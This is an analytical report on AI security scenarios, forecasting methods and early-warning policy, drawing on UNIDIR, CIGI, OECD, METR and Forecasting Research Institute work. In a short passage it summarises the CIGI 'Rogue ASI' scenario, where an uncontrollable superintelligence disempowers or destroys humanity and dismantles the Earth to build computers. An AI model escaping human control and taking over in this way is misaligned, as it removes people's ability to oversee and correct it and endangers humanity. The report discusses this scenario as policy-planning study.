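1. A project team of three formed a group of 22 experts that included themselves. Fifteen took part in most of the work, which took each of them about 28 hours. Thirteen of the 22 came from the UN's Western group, one from Africa and one from Latin America and the Caribbean. The team chose people for their knowledge and did not try to represent regions.
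2. The group listed 73 factors that shape the world, from access to nuclear technology to trust in institutions.
3. Each expert rated how strongly every factor influences every other, from 0 to 3. For more than 2,200 of over 5,000 pairs, the ratings covered the whole range from no influence to strong influence. A workshop discussed the 14 most divisive pairs, and the project team settled most of the rest.
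4. The team merged similar factors and cut the list to 20, partly by a vote of the experts.
5. The team wrote three to five possible outcomes for each factor, and the experts rated whether each pair of outcomes could logically occur together.
6. Software grouped the outcomes that fitted together into five clusters, and each cluster became a story.

Software was necessary because the published outcomes allow about 290 billion combinations. But it only processed the ratings, and three people had decided many of the disputed ratings.

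The fourth step mattered most for AI security, because "technological convergence" between AI and other dual-use technologies was on the long list but did not reach the final 20 factors. Broader factors on innovation and on turning technology into weapons did, but none of the five stories mentions AI by name. Healthcare also made the final list, and Grand-Clément suspects that the recent pandemic helped. Timing may have hurt AI, since the experts rated the factors in November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month.

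The table summarises the five stories. Its last two columns come from the project's main report, *International Security in 2045* (Grand-Clément, 2023). Before seeing the scenarios, 34 people rated how closely each possible outcome matched the future they expected and the future they wanted.

| Scenario | The world in 2045 | New technology | Match with expected future | Match with desired future |
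|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and Peace | Two rival blocs fight through small proxy wars | Innovation has stalled, and armies turn what exists into weapons | 70% | 15% |
| Waiting for Godot | Companies have more influence than states, and violence within countries is common | No new rules, but hardly any new weapons | 66% | 32% |
| Fragmented Fault Lines | Several wary blocs mostly avoid war, and countries are stable at home | New rules, but states still build weapons | 65% | 48% |
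| Paradise Lost | Great powers fight each other directly, and most governments are authoritarian | No rules and many new weapons | 61% | 2% |
| A Modern Utopia | States cooperate and conflict is rare | New rules keep technology out of weapons | 23% | 95% |

The percentages are not probabilities, since the "expected" column adds up to 285%. The sample was also narrow, as most of the 34 people worked for the UN and only eight represented governments, none of them African.

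More than 60 people then discussed the scenarios in five workshops. They worried even about the pleasant future, because people who had forgotten the horrors of war might stop working to prevent it. The participants identified 18 threats, and interviews with 22 people helped produce 67 options for dealing with the threats. One option is regular horizon scanning, with clear criteria for when a technology should go to states for discussion. Another is to give UN bodies broader mandates so that they can examine convergence, which had dropped out of the scenarios.

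Grand-Clément acknowledges that the list of threats is incomplete and that many participants were already close to the UN, which helps explain why the UN features so heavily in the results. The options are "not recommendations", and if states adopted several at once, it would be hard to tell which had worked.

### Scenarios of AI to 2030

Two more recent projects focus on AI. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to produce 30 possible futures. They chose five, favouring extreme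 ones because governments tend to neglect them.

In "AI Stall", AI barely improves but spreads through the economy, and criminals misuse it. In "Precarious Precipice", AI does many expert tasks, and nobody knows whether progress is about to level off or speed up. The other three scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In "Hypercompetition", several rivals control such systems, while in "Hyperpower", a single company or government does. In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control the system, and it disempowers or destroys humanity.

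Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should plan for superintelligence even if the chance of it within five years were only 5%, because so much is at stake. They think humans are highly unlikely to control such a system, at least if it arrives soon. They still included two scenarios in which humans do control it, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), concentrates on what AI might be able to do. It sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has two variants, such as one in which AI works well on computers but poorly in robots. Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out any of the four on the evidence available up to October 2025, and they gave no probabilities. Their work contributed to the International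 AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page.

| | Grand-Clément | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Hobbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| End year | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
| AI progress | Not a separate factor | From a stall to superintelligence | From a stall to AI that broadly surpasses people |
| Contributors | 22 experts, more than half from the Western group | About 30 people at a workshop in Ottawa | OECD staff, outside experts and nine national delegations, including Brazil and India |
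| Subject | Threats to disarmament and the UN | National and global security | AI's abilities |

A scanning body needs scenarios for both 2030 and 2045. Reforming the Security Council or a weapons treaty could take until 2045, but nobody can say much about what AI will be like then. Scenarios for 2030 can describe particular AI abilities, but this detail also makes them go out of date much faster.

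### Assumptions that 2026 has overtaken

Some of the 2030 scenarios are already out of date. In the OECD's "Progress Slows", AI systems in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. They can already do this in software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours about half the time. In Precarious Precipice, AI systems have a similar coding ability by 2030, but models reached it four years earlier.

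AI may reach the next level soon. In "Progress Continues", AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks that take people a month, or about 160 working hours. That is roughly six times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. METR found that task length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long software tasks in about nine months. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would take about 18 months. At either rate, AI would reach the 2030 level by mid-2028.

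The comparison is rough because the OECD's software projections count a task as done at an 80% success rate, which is harder to reach than METR's 50%, and because software is only one field. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD paper assumed. A government that uses "Progress Slows" as its cautious plan for 2030 is planning for capabilities that AI already has, at least in software.

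The UK government has already replaced its AI scenarios for 2030, less than halfway through the period they covered. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* contained five scenarios, and it published five new ones for 2030 in July 2026, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The Government Office for Science explains in *AI Scenarios 2030* that AI has advanced dramatically since 2023.

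A team can choose signposts, events that would show which future is arriving, rather than wait for its scenarios to feel old. The small country with the hospitals might choose the first time a downloadable model breaks into a hardened test network. Once horizon scanners report this, the country can rule out the two futures in which models this capable stay closed.

### Who acts in these futures

The authors' positions affect which countries make decisions in the stories. In one version of Hypercompetition, two American companies, two Chinese companies and one from an unnamed country control superintelligence. In another, the American and Chinese governments control it, while projects in Europe and the Middle East trail. Africa and Latin America do not appear in either version. Anyone without a superintelligence is at the mercy of those who have one, so most governments have no decisions to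 make in these stories.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's recommendations give other countries more to do. They write that if the leading powers won't cooperate, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later. That suits Canada, which has money, diplomats and AI researchers, but a government with one official working on AI may need a different role.

UNIDIR's stories rarely name countries, but they follow a similar pattern. Powerful states subjugate smaller ones in *Paradise Lost*, and most countries side with one of two superpowers in *War and Peace*. All states gain a greater say only in *A Modern Utopia*. Workshop participants discussing *Waiting for Godot* improved on this by suggesting that countries without powerful companies would have a reason to work together. The story might have included that idea from the start if more people from such countries had been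 in the original group.

A team in Nairobi could keep the assumptions of Hypercompetition but tell the story from Kenya's point of view. Suppose the American and Chinese companies each offer Kenya a free AI system to run its hospitals. If Kenya accepts one, the supplier can later threaten to switch the system off. If five East African countries negotiate together, they might get a guarantee of service for several years after any dispute. In this version, Kenya's health ministry has a decision to make, and it can start talking to its neighbours before the offer comes.

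Published AI security scenarios led from Africa, Asia or Latin America are hard to find. The UN Development Programme has a foresight manual for developing countries, but Grand-Clément describes it as a guide to reaching development goals. South Africa offers an older precedent on another subject. Twenty-two South Africans from rival political camps, business and universities met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, in 1991 and 1992 and wrote four scenarios for the end of apartheid. In one, called Icarus, a new government wrecks the economy by spending too much too quickly. Trevor Manuel, who helped write it, later became finance minister, though that doesn't prove that the scenario changed policy.

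A regional group could start with UNIDIR's material, which the institute published for others to reuse. Grand-Clément expects that different experts would produce different scenarios. Fifteen people working 28 hours each would work 420 hours in total, which would cost about $21,000 at an illustrative $400 a day, plus staff and software. The group should put convergence back on the list. It would also have to write new outcomes for "commitment to a rules-based order", because the published ones are identical to those for relations between states, apparently by mistake.

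### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Grand-Clément writes that participants might not have reached the same insights without the scenarios. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the project had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without them. Many of the threats participants identified were also in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a UN policy brief from 2023. Grand-Clément takes the overlap as a sign that these are core problems. It could also mean that participants who knew the UN well repeated its existing views.

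The oil company Shell is the best-known example of success with scenarios. It has used them since the 1970s, and they have a reputation for anticipating changes in the energy market. But Shell's record is weak evidence of how often scenarios work, because a company that used them and still missed a crisis would be less likely to become famous for its method.

A scanning body could test scenarios more fairly by giving 40 officials the same evidence on AI-assisted fraud, adding scenarios for a random half, and asking everyone to propose five preparations. Reviewers who don't know who had the scenarios would rate the proposals, and a year later the body would check which ones governments had funded. Even a second questionnaire after UNIDIR's workshops could have shown whether anyone's expectations had changed.

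Until such tests exist, the best argument for using scenarios is that they are fairly cheap and can show when a plan would work in only one future. This justifies using them for a few important decisions, but not producing a new set for every item on a ranked list.

### How scenario work fails

Officials may choose the middle scenario because it is the easiest to defend. For software, events have already overtaken "Progress Slows", even though it seems a sensible compromise between a stall and rapid progress. A team can discourage this choice by asking how each policy would perform in the worst future it is meant to handle, and by making someone in the meeting responsible for addressing that future.

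Perhaps more often, scenario exercises don't require anyone to make a decision. UNIDIR's *Road-Mapping the Future of International Peace and Security Starts Today* aimed to help states prepare for the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. At events before the summit, UNIDIR and the UN's disarmament office launched a video about three of the five scenarios. A video can interest people in the subject, but it doesn't help a delegation choose among 67 options. Comparing the effort each option would take with its likely benefit, as Grand-Clément suggests, would have been a more useful next step.

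The CIGI report has a related weakness. Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" policies, which help in most futures, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. This distinction is useful for a government that can't afford everything, but they recommend starting on both kinds as soon as possible and describe the cost as relatively modest. Few poor countries would consider it modest, since the list includes stockpiles, new systems for distributing income and backups in case the internet has to shut down.

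Organisers can avoid this by starting with a decision, such as whether a central bank should stop accepting a caller's voice as proof of identity by July 2027. The official who would sign the order should take part and give an answer within a month. If no official will do that, the team should probably choose another subject.

Readers can also mistake a vivid story for a likely one. The CIGI story of a rogue superintelligence ends with the system dismantling the Earth to build computers, which is much easier to remember than a paragraph about retraining workers. The number of scenarios about a risk doesn't show how likely it is either. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence because the authors wanted to examine neglected dangers, not because they thought it had a 60% chance of happening. A team should include with each story its reasons for choosing it, and estimate the likelihood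 of the events separately.

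## Estimating probabilities and checking past predictions

Even after rehearsing a crisis, a government needs some idea of how likely it is before deciding how much to spend on preventing it. If a panel ranks voice fraud ninth, the ranking doesn't show how many people will lose money or when, and nobody can check five years later whether it was correct. The scanning body first has to turn the concern into a question whose answer can later be observed.

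### Writing a question that events can settle

A forecasting question can be checked later if it specifies an event, a date and a source that will settle the answer. "Will voice cloning become a serious problem in East Africa?" lacks all three. A better version is "Will the central bank of Kenya, Tanzania or Uganda report, by the end of 2028, that criminals using cloned voices stole from at least 1,000 mobile-money customers in one year?" The team should then check whether any of these banks counts such cases. If none does, the answer will be "no" however common the fraud becomes, so the team needs another source, such as a fixed group of paid local observers.

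The detailed wording of a forecasting question can determine the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of more than 330 AI researchers, economists, and industry and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who predicted world events with unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments. In 2025 the institute asked panel members how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. The median answer for 2030 was about 20%.

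In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he put the probability of a mathematics problem being solved at only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Under the question's rules, a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. To count for 2027, a solution would therefore have had to be published by the end of 2025.

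In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation could take several years. The Clay institute can't recognise the solution before the autumn of 2028, so Mayland's 2% forecast will still earn an almost perfect score. But a government that had read the 2% as the chance of AI producing a solution by 2027 would have been badly misinformed. In a security question, the team should set separate deadlines for the event and its confirmation. For example, the question might require an attack to happen by the end of 2028 but give investigators until the end of 2029 to confirm it.

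Forecasts on similar questions may also not be comparable. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, counts a solution only if an AI system works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, but they were predicting a different event from the one the LEAP panel forecast.

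Mayland warns that if a question is badly defined, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". A team can catch many of these ambiguities beforehand by inventing three news stories and asking two colleagues to answer the question based on each one. If the colleagues disagree, the wording needs more work.

### Scoring two forecasters

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

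Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

In an invented example, Amina and Jonas forecast three events for the end of 2027.

| Event | Outcome | Amina | Squared gap | Jonas | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
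| A downloadable model takes over a hardened test network | Happened | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| An East African central bank bans identification by voice | Happened | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| A government confirms that a forged recording put its troops on alert | Did not happen | 10% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.087** | | **0.271** |

Jonas was closer on two of the three events, but his confident mistake about the central bank hurt his score so much that he would have done better by answering 50% for all three. This scoring method therefore discourages people from sounding more certain than they are.

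Three questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster, and scores on different sets of questions can't be compared, because some sets are easier. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports a score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model, but this doesn't show that the model is a worse forecaster than Amina.

With enough questions, a team can also check whether its forecasts are calibrated. For example, about one in ten of the events it gave a 10% chance should happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecast questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A team that is well calibrated on elections and sport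 may therefore be poorly calibrated on weapons.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability that each group assigned to four AI results that have since occurred.

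| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

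A general improvement in language models raised all the scores, so these four misses are closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than to four independent ones. The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

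Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

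### Biology forecasts that erred in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

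Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. The model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*.

A later survey suggests that experts still put the yearly risk below 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the respondents were different people and the definition of an outbreak also covered $1 trillion in damage. Still, it is a reason to doubt that answers to "what if"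 questions predict what people will believe once the condition has been met.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices would find. This time the forecasters expected too much of AI.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
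| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their predictions were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so their larger error could also be due to chance.

The experts in the 2025 study expected AI to pass a written test later than it did, and the forecasters in the later study overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. A scanning body should therefore divide "AI-enabled biological risk" into three questions: when models will pass a given test, how much they will help people in a trial, and how many attacks or outbreaks will follow. The second question is the most neglected, and a new trial can answer it within months. Forecasters in the follow-up survey expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

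### The expert panel and the pull of the old trend

LEAP's forecasts from 2026 went out of date even faster. In April and May, its members predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

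The experts' forecast that task length would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months assumed a doubling about every seven months, the slow end of the range the UN AI Panel cites. At the fast end, a doubling every four months, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted six. He explains that his earlier forecasts were too low because he had often chosen values midway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

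In mathematics, the errors were larger. Todd's forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most, yet the best score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated what AI could do but correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and a different selection might have shown smaller errors.

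Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favourable picture for that year. The median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research skills. But it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test whose result matters most for security. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters called the test hard without checking how fast scores were rising.

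A scanning body can guard against this by calculating the trend forecast before it asks panellists for their opinions. Panellists may depart from the forecast, but they have to write down why. The body then takes the median of their answers. It later checks whether the departures were more accurate than the trend forecast, and if they weren't, it should use the trend forecast.

The panel's longer-term forecasts need more caution. The median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work for a reasonable price, will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039. The panel itself decides whether such a system exists, because more than half its members have to agree that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute previously revised its report *Introducing LEAP*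 after readers objected to the framing of a question that also relied on the panel's own later judgement.

### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems have also become good at forecasting, which could help governments that can't afford a team of human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark.

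Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters answered in 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update, and the institute has had to estimate how they would do on later questions. Many questions were also about things like sports results or temperatures, which are easier to look up than an emerging danger.

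In a more recent contest with live human opponents, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of the best ten, so a ministry can't just average the forecasts of every available system.

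A small foreign ministry could now use AI to get near-expert forecasts on ordinary questions about the next few months without hiring anyone. But the questions that matter most to it are usually conditional, such as how much a ban on voice identification would reduce fraud. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions among the problems that remain open for AI forecasters.

### What became of past horizon scans

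Horizon scans rarely give probabilities, so reviewers usually can't calculate a Brier score for them. Instead, they check what became of each issue. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the 15 issues from their first global conservation scan, in 2009. Five issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

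The scan's hit rate was about a third if only widespread effects count as hits, and about 73% if moderate effects also count. Because the scan had only 15 issues, the statistical range around the 73% figure is wide, from roughly 48% to 89%.

How the team judged the issues matters more. Sutherland and colleagues reviewed their own work, following each issue through scientific papers and the news. Such coverage measures attention, which a scan can create by interesting researchers in a subject. Attention can also lag behind importance. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* compared how relevant people considered a set of research questions with how many review articles had covered them. It found that few reviews had addressed some highly relevant questions, several of them on freshwater. Counting publications alone would have suggested that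 these questions had faded.

There is also no comparison with the issues the 2009 panel rejected. If most of those grew as well, the panel's choices added little. An AI scanning body should keep a record of the issues it rejects and check them on the same date as the ones it selects. It should also list important events from the period that nobody had proposed, since a scan with a high hit rate may still have missed the worst danger.

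These checks are easier if the original issue was specific. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019), written by the conservation scan's organisers, says that the most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. A reviewer can find out whether lionfish arrived, but would struggle to check a prediction about "invasive species". The whole scan had a budget of £9,000 a year, so a scanning body could afford to set aside money for reviews. For AI, it should hold them after one and three years rather than ten.

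In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997, some of them for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range security forecasts can therefore have some value. The result may not apply to AI, however, because nuclear programmes usually take many years and need large facilities, while a new AI model can change the outlook in a month.

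### Warnings that prevent the event

A good warning can look like a false alarm if it leads people to prevent the harm. Suppose a scanning body gives a 60% chance that voice fraud will empty thousands of bank accounts in a country. The central bank responds by banning identification by voice, and almost nobody loses money. The forecast would then get a poor Brier score.

Forecasters can give one probability for a world in which governments act and another for a world in which they don't, as the 2025 biological study did. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on DNA orders. The difference gives governments an idea of how much these measures might reduce the risk, but forecasters can't score both estimates because only one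 of the two worlds will exist.

Comparing places can partly make up for this. If ten central banks ban voice identification and ten others don't, and losses rise only in the second group, the warning was probably right in both. The countries with bans might also have had better police or richer bank customers, so reviewers should compare losses before the ban as well. A scanning body can also score the predicted steps that precautions don't affect. For example, a ban on voice identification doesn't change when a free tool first imitates Hausa speakers convincingly.

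### Disasters too rare to score

Even without any prevention, it could take decades to learn whose estimate of a rare disaster was better. The biological study's two estimates of the yearly chance of a large epidemic were 0.3% and 1.5%. The chance of ten years without a large epidemic is 97% if the lower estimate is right and 86% if the higher one is. It would take about 190 epidemic-free years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

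The Brier score is also misleading for rare events. If an event has a true yearly chance of 1%, it won't happen in about 99 years out of 100, and in each of those years a forecaster who said 0.1% will score better than one who said 1%. The lower forecast will score worse only in a year when the event happens.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that score people strictly on short-term accuracy while trying new ways to advance long-term debates that tend to stall. The hope is that good short-term forecasters will also judge catastrophic risks better. The 2022 tournament gives little support for this so far, because participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. A scanning body can use short-term scores to decide whom to believe about next year's models, but those scores are not enough to settle a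 dispute about extinction risk.

### Forecasters from too few countries

A good forecasting score on one country's affairs is also weak evidence of skill on another's. Several LEAP questions concern the United States, such as those on AI's effect on society there or the share of US taxi rides in driverless cars. Someone who does well on these questions may know nothing about mobile-money fraud in Tanzania. The institute's summaries show separate results for experts, superforecasters and the public, but not for different regions.

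A narrow panel also gains less from averaging, because people who read the same news make the same mistakes. If forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* forecasters, compared with one person's, is:

√(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging the estimates of 40 forecasters cuts the typical error to 16% of one person's if their errors are completely independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging cuts the typical error only to 72%, and recruiting 400 similar people would barely help. Lowering the correlation to 0.2, perhaps by recruiting people who use different sources and languages, would cut the error to 47%. These correlations are illustrative, and new members help only if their own errors are not much larger than those of existing members.

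The choice of questions can also exclude countries. Question writers prefer sources that publish regular figures, which are more common in rich countries. A region that proposes a question should also name a local source that can settle it. The body should publish scores by region and subject, because a panel with a good overall average could be excellent on questions about American software and poor on questions about African fraud.

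### Do numbers give false precision?

Many officials distrust security forecasts because a figure like 0.3% makes a guess look like a measurement. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the biological risk at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A minister who sees only the median won't know how much the forecasters disagreed.

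A common argument for numerical probabilities is that a forecast without a number is still a guess. If an agency writes that an attack is "likely", one reader may think of 55% and another of 90%, and nobody can show afterwards that the agency was wrong. Decisions also imply probabilities. A ministry that refuses to spend $1 million on a measure certain to prevent a $200 million loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 0.5%. If the ministry writes that figure down, a colleague can challenge it.

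The reply is a convincing argument for stating probabilities, but it doesn't justify publishing a median alone. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes a better approach. It works from the results of capability tests to an estimate of harm, gives the ranges of estimates from experts and forecasters, and calls for better evidence. Readers who reject one assumption can see which part of the estimate depends on it.

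A scanning body should publish the full question, the number of forecasters and the range of their answers, and should round its figures. For a large epidemic in 2028, it could write "between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100, with no agreement on where in that range". Governments may find such a wide range frustrating, but it shows that experts disagree widely and that new evidence would be worth paying for. After Parry and colleagues showed 65 of the forecasters the results of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them, and the range narrowed considerably.

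## Turning warnings into decisions by states

A forecast protects people only if a government spends money or changes a rule in response. Governments often do neither, even when the forecast is correct.

In August 2010 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a UN food security unit warned that drought could cause a food crisis in Somalia. They repeated the warning as the rains failed, but donors gave little extra money until the UN declared a famine in two regions on 20 July 2011, eleven months after the first warning. A study for the two organisations later estimated that about 258,000 people had died, roughly half of them children under five.

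### Why good warnings go unused

The warnings about Somalia reached dozens of donors, UN agencies and charities, but none had a duty to act first. Warnings about AI can go unanswered for the same reason. If a scanning body reports that downloadable models will soon be able to break into well-defended networks, the health ministry, the central bank and the power company may each assume that someone else is dealing with it.

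The existing threshold for famine was met too late. The UN's definition required that at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, that more than 30% of children be acutely malnourished, and that more than two people in every 10,000 die each day. Donors had made no comparable commitment for the months before that, so they finally acted only when a threshold that included a death rate was met. An AI threshold such as "a confirmed attack that kills 100 people" would also be met only after people had died.

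The costs of acting also come before the benefits. A ministry pays for prevention from this year's budget, but its minister gets little credit because the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, perhaps under another government.

Finally, people may distrust whoever gives the warning. Al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled much of southern Somalia, dismissed the declaration of famine as propaganda and kept many aid agencies out. If a warning about AI is based on an American company's own tests, some governments may see it as advertising, and others as an excuse to withhold technology.

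### The arithmetic of false alarms

An invented example shows why a government should often act on warnings that will probably prove wrong. Suppose a scanning body examines 1,000 issues, 20 of which turn into crises. It flags 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980.

| | Turns into a crisis | Comes to nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

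Only 16 of the 114 flagged issues become crises, so a flagged issue has a 14% chance of becoming one. Suppose a crisis costs 100, and preparation costs 2 and halves the loss. Preparing for a flagged issue then saves 14% of 50, or 7, on average, which is well above the cost of 2. Without the scan, the government knows only that 2% of issues become crises. Preparing for an issue would then save only 1 on average, which is less than it costs.

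In general, preparation pays when:

probability of a crisis > cost of preparing ÷ loss avoided

Here that means a probability above 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. Preparing after every flag would therefore still be worthwhile if the scan flagged up to 39% of the harmless issues, instead of 10%.

Six out of seven flags are false alarms, and if the issues are independent, there is a 47% chance that the first five will all be false alarms. A minister who has paid for five sets of preparations and seen no crisis may well stop reading the notices. The scanning body should state beforehand how many false alarms to expect, so that ministers can judge it on dozens of flags rather than on the latest one.

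Short terms in office make this worse. If the crises come evenly over ten years and the minister expects to leave after two, only 1.4 of the expected saving of 7 falls in those two years. Preparing is still worthwhile for the country, but not for a minister who counts only that period. A central fund would help, because no department would have to give up its own projects to pay for preparations.

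Preparing also costs more in some countries than in others. A country that has to fly in engineers might pay 8 for the same protection, and would then be right to ignore the flag. If four neighbours shared the engineers and each paid 2, preparing would be worthwhile for all of them. For poor countries, cheaper preparation may therefore matter as much as a more accurate scan.

### The Security Council's part

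The Security Council is the most powerful body that could receive a warning, because its decisions can bind every UN member state. But five of its 15 members, including the United States and China, can each veto those decisions.

Switzerland held a debate on anticipating the effects of scientific developments during its presidency of the UN Security Council in October 2024. Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting* (2024), a machine-written account that carries a warning about possible errors, summarises the positions. Sierra Leone said scientific advances often widen the gap between developed and developing countries. Algeria asked the Council to make that gap a priority, and Mozambique proposed panels of scientists, technologists and ethicists to monitor new technologies. Russia and China also stressed the needs of developing countries. The United States spoke about weapons in space, autonomous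 weapons and the use of technology to abuse human rights.

Britain's ambassador, Woodward, came closest to the idea of convergence. In *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*, she told the Council that it had to stay ahead of emerging threats, particularly where advances in neurotechnology, engineering biology and AI intersect and compound one another.

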